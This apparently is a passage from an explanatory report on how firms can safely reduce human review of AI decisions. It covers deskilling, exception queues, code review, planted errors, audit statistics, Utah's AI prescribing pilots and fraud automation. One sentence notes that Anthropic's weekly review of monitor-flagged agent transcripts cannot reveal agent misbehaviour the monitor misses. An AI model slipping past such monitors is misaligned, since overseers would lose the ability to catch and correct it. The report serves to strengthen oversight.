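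In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI software. They measured the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
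| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the software. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than before. Six doctors found less at the end than at the start, and five found more.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss may therefore fade once doctors stop using the software. The Norwegian study could also have missed a real decline. For the experienced doctors, its results are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

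Neither study shows what happens to people who stop handling routine cases, because all the doctors kept performing whole colonoscopies, with or without help. A reviewer who sees only exceptions gives up much more practice than these doctors did, so the loss of skill could be larger.

### What a queue of exceptions does to a reviewer

Sending reviewers only the exceptions should make errors less rare among the cases they read. In the invoice example, a reviewer finds an error in 4% of cases when reading everything and in 20% when reading only the queue.

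| | Reading every invoice | Reading only the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices read | 1,000 | 150 |
| Wrong invoices | 40 | 30 |
| Share wrong | 4% | 20% |
| Correct invoices | 960 | 120 |

If the laboratory results carry over, someone who reviews only the exceptions should miss a smaller share of the errors among them. This is an argument for reviewing only the exceptions. It also means that a reviewer's miss rate under full review may be a poor guide to their miss rate once the routine cases are removed.

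But the luggage game suggests that reviewers tend to miss a rare kind of error even when errors overall are common. Suppose one invoice in 5,000 carries a fraudster's bank details, and the routing rule always sends that invoice to a person. The rule sends 750 of the 5,000 invoices to review, so the reviewer sees the fraud in one case out of 750, or 0.13%. That is about as rare as the items that players usually missed. The reviewer may even learn to look in the wrong place, because most of the other errors in the queue are misread totals and dates.

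The queue's other drawback is that its reviewer sees fewer correct invoices, 120 instead of 960, as the last row of the table shows. People learn to recognise a strange invoice partly by reading ordinary ones, and even those 120 aren't ordinary, because something about each made the software stop it. A new employee who had only worked on this queue might not know what a supplier's usual invoice looks like. This argument is plausible and consistent with Bainbridge's, but the colonoscopy studies don't test it, and an experienced reviewer may need few reminders.

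The gain in attention can also disappear as the model improves. If a better model misread only 4 invoices in 1,000 and the rule still sent 150 to people, including 3 of the misread ones, errors would make up 2% of the queue. That is half the rate reviewers saw when they checked every invoice. The firm could shrink the queue to compensate, but that would risk leaving more errors in the automatic path.

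### Code review under a growing load

Three studies from 2026 show how human code review changed as AI wrote more of the code. None counted the faults reviewers missed, so they are evidence only about reviewers' effort.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5-fold.

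The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed near 50%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

These percentages don't show that reviewers did more work in total, though they spread it over far more code. For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now had about 310. The number with a written human comment therefore rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 100. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

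Reviewers may approve a pull request without comment because they read it carefully and found nothing wrong, so the decline in comments doesn't prove that they became careless. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones (reverts) didn't rise, which gives some support to the view that the lost comments would have identified few serious bugs, although the new AI reviewers may have caught those bugs instead. He and his colleagues warn that reverts miss many defects and incidents, and that one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools isn't typical.

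Reviewers also did not approve AI's code more readily than people's. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-authored drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge. The thinner review seems to come from the volume of code rather than greater trust in AI.

Public projects moved in the opposite direction. The averages quoted earlier from *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, with roughly a third of pull requests merged without human review, cover the whole study period. When the researchers instead pooled the pull requests from all 2,860 repositories, the share of agents' pull requests merged without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the share for people, about 14%.

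Much of that review came from the developer who had run the agent. On average, somebody else took part in reviewing 25% of a project's agent-written pull requests, while somebody other than the author took part in reviewing 48% of its human-written ones. Counting the developer as a reviewer raises the first figure to about 66% and makes agent-written code appear to get more independent review than human-written code. How the developer is counted matters for rare errors, because the developer who instructed the agent may share the misunderstanding that produced the fault. The study covers only public projects that already had agent-written pull requests, and its data don't include discussions held elsewhere.

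The third study, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, covers 1.02 million pull requests in 207 open-source projects. It compares the period before each project used AI reviewers with later periods in which language models and then agents took part. Review time per thousand lines fell by 2.5 days in the group of projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, and by 4.5 days in the group that adopted them mainly once agents arrived. The researchers found no matching improvement in review quality.

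The study measures quality by the absence of warning signs, such as a missing description, a change of more than 500 lines or a decision that takes over two days. Pull requests reviewed with AI showed more of these signs than those reviewed only by people. Most of the difference came from the sign for one reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. A project that runs the same AI tool on everything will trigger that sign automatically, so the result is weak evidence about whether more bugs got through. The study also reports only associations, and projects may have used AI on different kinds of change.

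The paper found that in most reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents, the agent summarised the change and a person replied with one short comment. One reviewer wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project merged the change. This could be sensible confidence in a small fix or automation bias, and counting approvals can't distinguish between them.

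### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments in their meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They found that people and AI together did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came in tasks where people had to make a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse than the AI's own.

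The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they provide little evidence of how good today's models are. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision on every case after seeing the AI's advice, whereas a routing rule gives people only some of the cases. The pattern still suggests that a firm should keep reviewers for the kinds of case they judge better than the software does, and check that they do judge them better.

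A trial from the same year shows that people can lose most of a good model's benefit by using it badly. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the trial, in which 50 doctors each worked through up to six written cases. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

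Later results are somewhat better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial found a modest improvement when doctors used GPT-4, and that other work suggests larger benefits when doctors are trained to use AI or the software fits into how they work. In the MASAI trial, radiologists working with AI also found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. Doctors working with AI therefore don't always perform poorly, but these are average scores, which rare mistakes barely affect.

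### Planted errors and other remedies

Several ways of making people search more carefully have failed in the laboratory. Becker and colleagues list attempts that didn't reduce the low-prevalence effect: showing people which parts of the image they hadn't looked at, making them wait before answering, and splitting the image in half. Filming people improved their searching overall but didn't close the gap between rare and common targets. Studies of having two people search have produced mixed results.

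One experiment eliminated the effect by asking people to pick the item that looked most like a target, rather than say whether a target was there. But with this method, people pick an item even when there is no target. When other researchers then asked people whether the chosen item was a real target, the effect came back.

Planting known errors works better. Many countries do this in airport security, where software adds images of weapons to scans of real bags and afterwards tells the screener they were fake. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe's group tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised the detection of rare ones, and that these bursts also raised false alarms.

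Becker and colleagues scattered planted targets through the task instead. In one of their experiments, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters, and the miss rate on the real targets fell from 32% to 24%. False alarms didn't rise noticeably. The method added a lot of work, since the researchers planted about one target for every three real cases. At that rate, the invoice firm would have to add 50 fake errors to its queue of 150.

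The benefit also didn't spread to other kinds of target. In another experiment, where every planted target was the same letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other one. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at items resembling the letter the researchers had planted most often, without inspecting more of the display. A firm that planted only arithmetic errors might therefore get reviewers who check the arithmetic but still overlook a changed bank account. Planting may not beat simpler arrangements either, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it didn't improve detection over having each scan read twice.

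Planted errors are more clearly useful for measuring reviewers. The organisation knows where each error is, so it can calculate a miss rate directly, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers. The results would also reveal the rubber-stamping that Green worries about. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and somebody has to remove them before release. Removal is easy for a fake invoice but takes more care for a fault in working code.

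Another remedy is to show reviewers the reasons for the machine's answer, but the results so far are disappointing. In the study of rare blood diseases, doctors who saw the model's reasoning were still misled by its biased answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

Giving reviewers evidence they can check may help more than giving them an explanation. The same review reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. This suggests showing the scanned line of an invoice next to the figure the model read from it, or running the test that a code change is meant to fix. This is a reasonable inference, but it still needs to be tested by measuring how many more errors reviewers catch.

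### Testing reviewers in their own queue

A firm could settle most of this for its own work by randomly assigning reviewers to three groups. One would review every case, another only the exceptions, and the third the exceptions mixed with some ordinary cases. The firm would plant the same errors in each group's work, including kinds that reviewers rarely see, and record misses and false alarms separately for each kind. Within each group, half the reviewers could write down their own answer before seeing the machine's, so that the firm could measure how much the machine's answer influences them.

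The planted errors would have to stay rare, or they would improve the attention that the firm is trying to measure. If the firm planted one error in every 200 cases, a reviewer who handled 100 cases a day would see about ten a month, and 20 reviewers would see about 200 between them. The trial should run for about a year, because skills may fade slowly. Every few months, all the reviewers should work through the same set of cases without AI.

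If reviewers who see only exceptions catch as many rare errors as those who see everything, the loss of routine practice isn't a strong reason to keep full review. If they catch fewer, the third group's results would show whether adding some ordinary cases restores their performance. If all three groups miss most of the rare errors, the firm can't count on human review to stop them and would do better to spend the money on other checks or on limiting the damage.

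## How much auditing is needed before review can be withdrawn

A firm that withdraws reviewers from routine cases needs to know how many of those cases then go wrong. It can't learn this from the cases that people still review. In the invoice example, reviewers would have found the same 24 errors in their queue whether the other 850 invoices contained 10 errors, as the example assumed, or 200.

Anthropic has the same difficulty with its agents. People read about 50 transcripts each week, but a monitor has already flagged them, so the sample can't show how much misbehaviour the monitor misses.

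In a random audit, every automatically passed case is equally likely to be sampled, so the sample's error rate is a fair estimate of the rate among all such cases, including errors that no check is designed to catch. But when errors are rare, auditors may have to read thousands of correct cases before the estimate is precise enough to be useful.

### The rule of three

Suppose a share p of the automatic passes are wrong and auditors examine n of them at random. Each one has a probability of 1 − p of being right, so the chance that all n are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit:

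(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If auditors find no errors in n cases, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, meaning that a higher rate would produce a clean audit less than 5% of the time.

| Random audits with no errors found | Error rate could still be as high as |
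|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

One error in the sample raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

These numbers make the cost rule expensive to apply where errors do great harm. With $5 reviews and $100,000 errors, the rule's threshold was 1 in 20,000. Showing that the error rate is below that takes about 60,000 clean audits, or $300,000. A payments company with 10 million cases a year could easily afford this, but a firm with 10,000 would have to review every case for six years, and its software would have changed long before it finished.

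The rule also assumes that auditors catch every error in the items they check. If they miss 20%, the limit rises to 3.75/n, and if they miss 70%, it rises to 10/n. Because errors are rare among automatic passes, auditors may well miss some, so the firm should measure their miss rate with planted errors and adjust the limit.

A clean audit gives the weakest evidence about rare kinds of case. If a kind makes up one case in 1,000, an audit of 500 cases has a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of including none. An audit of 3,000 would include about three. If all three were right, the error rate for that kind could still be as high as 63%.

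### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health assesses patients with acne and prescribes treatment. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of how physician review decreases. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month and every case involving an escalation or a side effect.

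If physicians found nothing wrong in 500 cases, the true error rate could be as high as 0.6%. At that rate, 120 of 20,000 patients would receive wrong prescriptions. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as roughly the next 500 patients, which would bring the total to 600 and the upper limit on the error rate to 0.5%.

Nolla can advance without a clean record, however, if it has 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If physicians disagreed with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%. Many disagreements would be harmless differences of opinion, so this isn't an estimate of harm. But seeing no serious events among 100 patients only rules out a rate above about 3%, and the first stage can end after four weeks, before slower harms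 would appear.

Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Finding no errors in that many randomly selected cases would put the error rate below 0.03%, but Fadul didn't say how many errors the tests found, and the test cases may differ from those of patients who sign up.

The case for the pilot rests more on limiting harm than on these samples. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Nolla's AI can prescribe only low-risk topical treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The state forbids it to prescribe any oral drug, including isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects. Fixed rules block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne, and the company can advance only if it has missed none of these "hard stops". Patients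 can consult a physician for free at any hour. Any severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours and returns the whole system to full physician review.

These limits reduce the harm an error can do. An error rate of 0.6% seems tolerable for a cream that a patient can stop using, but it would be alarming for isotretinoin. Auditing can't replace the limits, because a physician who audits a questionnaire won't see a pregnancy that the patient left off it.

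The monthly sample should detect a common fault fairly quickly. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and 10 are wrong, a 10% sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one wrong prescription in any month, and a 96% chance over three months. If only one is wrong, the chance is 10% a month.

Utah requires a longer record from Legion Health, whose AI renews existing psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, a physician reviews the first 250 requests before they are approved, and the pilot advances only if physicians agree with the AI on more than 98% of them. Physicians then review the next 1,000 after the fact and must agree on more than 99% before the pilot moves to random monthly samples. Legion could advance with up to 4 disagreements in the first group and 9 in the second, and the true disagreement rates could then be as high as 3.6% and 1.6%.

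The state has also changed the test for Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Doctronic could originally apply to end full review after 250 prescriptions in total, so a few popular drugs could have made up most of the record. Now it needs 250 for each group of medications. Even 250 prescriptions without an error would only put a group's error rate below 1.2%, but the old rule might have provided almost no evidence about the rarer groups.

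Doctronic's early results show why agreement rates are hard to interpret. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When a physician asked for more information instead of approving, a second physician reviewed the case. With these second reviews included, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Because only renewals the first physician hadn't approved got a second review, it could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also send a second physician some of the renewals that the first had approved.

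Slides from the State of Utah report that clinicians agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other, which would make 91% look better. The severity of the disagreements matters more than either percentage. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page rated the reported disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", based on analyses the company supplied. Seven months in, physicians were still approving every renewal, which suggests that the state isn't treating the stages as a formality.

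### How lawyers sample discarded documents

Lawyers have used random audits of this kind for years. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the other's requests, and there may be millions to search. Software ranks the documents by likely relevance, and lawyers discard those below a cutoff without reading them. To estimate what the software missed, they then read a random sample of the discarded documents. Grossman and Cormack's 2013 glossary of the field defines "elusion" as the share of discarded documents that are relevant.

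Suppose the software discards 800,000 documents, and lawyers find 20 relevant ones among the 2,000 they read from that pile. Elusion is about 1%, so the discarded pile probably contains about 8,000 relevant documents, with a plausible range of roughly 5,000 to 12,000.

Whether that is a good result depends on how many relevant documents the lawyers found elsewhere.

| Relevant documents found | Estimated number missed | Elusion | Miss rate |
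|---|---|---|---|
| 92,000 | 8,000 | 1% | 8% |
| 8,000 | 8,000 | 1% | 50% |

As in the invoice example, a low error rate among the automatic passes can hide a high miss rate.

Auditors may defer to earlier decisions if they know what those decisions were. In 2018, a federal court in Illinois addressed this risk in a price-fixing case against chicken producers. Its protocol required an expert to read 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant and 2,000 that the software had excluded, without knowing which group each document came from. The same design would work for invoices or prescriptions, where auditors might otherwise approve a case because they know the software passed it.

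### Thresholds with a guarantee

So far, the audit has tested a routing rule chosen in advance. Conformal risk control instead uses labelled cases to choose the rule's threshold (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, *Conformal Risk Control*, 2024).

A firm starts with n cases for which it knows the right answers. For each possible confidence threshold, it counts k, the number of cases that would have passed automatically with a wrong answer. It then chooses the most lenient threshold for which

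(k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest risk the firm will accept. The added 1 treats the next case as though it were certain to be an error. With 999 labelled cases and a limit of 1%, the firm can choose the most lenient threshold that lets through no more than 9 errors.

The method then guarantees that the next case has at most a 1% chance of passing automatically with a wrong answer. Because the 1% is a share of all cases, up to 2% of the automatic answers could be wrong if the firm automates half its cases. The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of labelled cases the firm might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too lenient.

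*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) offers a stronger guarantee for AI judges, models that decide which of two answers a person would prefer. The judge simulates several human annotators, and its confidence depends on how far the simulated annotators agree. The researchers use examples labelled by people to set a confidence threshold, so that verdicts above it match human preferences at a chosen rate with high probability. When a cheap model's confidence falls below its threshold, the case goes to a stronger model. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and a firm could send the case to a person.

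On a set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while judging almost 80% of the comparisons. That guarantee is useful for ranking chatbots, where people often disagree anyway. A firm paying invoices would need a far stricter limit. The rule of three still applies, so to guarantee an error rate below 0.1%, the firm would need about 3,000 labelled cases above the threshold, even if the judge got every one right.

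Both methods assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones so closely that, if the two sets were shuffled together, nobody could tell which cases were new. A new type of fraud, a new supplier's invoice format or a model update can break this assumption, and neither method detects when that happens. Even a change in the mix of questions can be enough, as the earlier evidence on confidence thresholds showed.

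### Auditing fraud decisions when fraud changes

The assumption fails more often in fraud detection than in most work, because fraudsters adapt. Banks also learn about errors late, since a customer may take weeks to dispute a payment. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes a way to decide whether the evidence is good enough and recent enough for a bank to keep automating. A model scores each payment. The bank approves those with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to analysts.

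Deng first proves that past outcomes alone can't put a limit on present risk. Imagine two banks whose records of payments, scores and known outcomes are identical up to this morning. The payments approved today are all honest at one bank and all fraudulent at the other, but nobody has complained yet. Any rule that relies only on these records will make the same decision at both banks, so it can't guarantee a low error rate at both, even if the past outcomes come from random audits.

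The bank therefore has to assume some limit on how fast risk can rise. Deng's method keeps auditing a random share of the automatic decisions and counts the age of those audits against them. The bank may automate a range of scores only if

upper limit from the audits + (L × average age of the audits) ≤ permitted error rate

Here L is the fastest rise in risk per day that the bank thinks possible, not the cost of an error as in the cost rule. The bank must set L before looking at the audit results. Using older audits lowers the first term by making the sample larger, but raises the second.

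Deng illustrates the calculation with one day of online payments. The record contained 6,643 audits with an average age of 15 days, and 85 of the audited payments were fraudulent. This put the upper limit at 1.906%, just under the permitted 2%, and Deng set L at zero. If the bank had allowed for a rise of 0.01 percentage points a day, the total would have exceeded 2%, and the bank would have had to automate a narrower range of scores.

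Of the day's 3,267 payments, the system approved 2,777 automatically, and analysts had to decide the other 490, or 15%. They also had to audit 308 of the automatic approvals, which brought the review workload to 798 payments, or 24.4% of the total.

Deng tested the method on three public datasets, with these average results when L was zero:

| Dataset | Permitted fraud among approvals | Share audited | Automated | Review workload |
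|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 2% | 10% | 84.4% | 24.1% |
| European card payments | 0.1% | 20% | 67.4% | 46.0% |
| Bitcoin transactions | 2% | 30% | 81.3% | 43.1% |

Automation and workload add up to more than 100% because an audited payment counts in both. A bank that planned its staff from the Bitcoin automation rate would expect people to review 19% of transactions, but they would review 43%. The averages also hide busy periods. For the European card payments, people had to review every payment in at least 5% of the hours tested.

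More auditing can lower or raise the workload. In a separate comparison on the online payments, auditing 5% of automatic decisions left a workload of 27.0%. At 10%, it fell to 23.2% because the extra evidence let the system automate more. At 30%, it rose to 37.6% because the audits took more time than they saved.

The automation rates depend heavily on the assumption that risk doesn't rise. If the bank allowed for a daily rise equal to 1% of the permitted rate (0.02 percentage points for the online payments), automation of those payments fell from 84.4% to 53.0%. With an allowance of 2.5%, it fell to 5.4%. Too low an allowance can let unsafe policies through. In a stress test on policies whose true risk was slightly over the limit, the method authorised them up to 99.96% of the time if it assumed risk wouldn't rise when it could. With the right allowance, it authorised them at most about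 4% of the time, but it also authorised only 29.5% of the safe policies.

Deng offers no reliable way to estimate L. The past data were too sparse, and changes in the scores don't show whether fraud itself has changed. The bank has to make a judgement and accept responsibility for it. This is a weakness, though other methods share it, often in a less visible form. A bank that audits only once is in effect assuming that L will stay at zero.

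On these datasets, the extra care brought little visible benefit. A simpler policy that set its thresholds once, from early audits, also kept average fraud among approvals within the limits. It automated slightly less of the online payments but more of the other two datasets, and it required less review work on those two. Continued auditing would be more useful if fraud changed sharply.

Deng also simulated the audits, using the datasets' recorded outcomes, so the simulated auditors made no mistakes. The guarantee is also based on the number of payments rather than their value. Among the European card payments approved automatically, fraud's share of the money was about three times its share of the transactions. A bank using the cost rule would have to audit large payments separately.

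### Auditing unusual cases more heavily

A firm can learn much more about rare types of case from the same number of audits by auditing those types at a higher rate. If 1% of its automatic passes are of an unusual type, 1,000 audits spread evenly would include only about 10 of them. Even if all 1,000 audits were clean, the firm would know little about the error rate for that type.

| How the firm picks the cases | Routine cases audited | Unusual cases audited | Highest plausible error rate, routine | Highest plausible error rate, unusual |
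|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all passes | 990 | 10 | 0.3% | 26% |
| Half from each type | 500 | 500 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The even split doubles the limit for routine cases but lowers the limit for unusual ones from 26% to 0.6%. The firm still has to pick cases at random within each type.

A team that oversamples unusual cases also has to weight the results when it calculates an overall error rate. Suppose auditors found 1 error among 500 routine cases and 50 among 500 unusual ones, so that 5.1% of the sample was wrong. If unusual cases make up only 1% of all cases, the overall error rate is (0.99 × 0.2%) + (0.01 × 10%), or about 0.3%, far below the 5.1% in the sample. Reporting only the overall rate would hide the fact that one unusual case in ten is wrong.

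The firm should choose the types by stakes as well as rarity, as Anthropic does when it weights its sample of approved code changes towards the riskier ones. It shouldn't rely on the model's confidence, since the model is confident when it makes some of the worst errors. The firm should also audit some passes chosen at random from all of them, because it can't select a hidden type by label.

### A record for each further step

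The firm has to fix its tolerable error rate and sample size in advance. If it checks the results every week and withdraws reviewers as soon as the results seem good enough, it will act on a lucky run more than 5% of the time. Testing many types also makes a lucky run more likely. For 95% confidence in the results for ten types together, the upper bound on each type's error rate after n clean audits is about 5.3/n instead of 3/n, so each type needs nearly twice as many clean audits to meet the same tolerable rate.

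Suppose a firm will tolerate an error rate of 0.5% in one type of case, and planted errors show that its reviewers miss 20%. It then needs 750 cases in which they find nothing wrong. The steps might look like this:

| Step | Record that would justify it | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Review every case after release instead of before | 750 clean cases under full review, and evidence that the firm can undo an error before it does serious harm | One serious error, or delays that let errors do harm before review |
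| Audit a random sample instead of reviewing every case | 750 more clean cases after release, followed for long enough that slow harms would appear | An upper limit above 0.5% |
| Audit a smaller sample | Enough recent audits to keep the limit below 0.5% without the older ones | A new model, a new kind of customer or a new source of cases |

The second step needs its own record because the cases may change once people stop approving them first. For example, patients who know that a physician won't see their answers may answer less carefully. Before the state approves the Nolla pilot's move to sampling, it could publish the number of prescriptions, disagreements and missed hard stops for each drug, so that outsiders could calculate these limits.

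Even at the last step, the firm has to keep auditing some cases, because the evidence goes out of date. If it wants 750 results from the past six months, it has to audit 1,500 cases of that type a year. This is 3% of the work if it handles 50,000 such cases a year. If it handles only 1,000, even reviewing all of them wouldn't produce enough evidence, so the firm should either have people keep reviewing every case or find a way to make the errors less harmful and accept a higher error rate.
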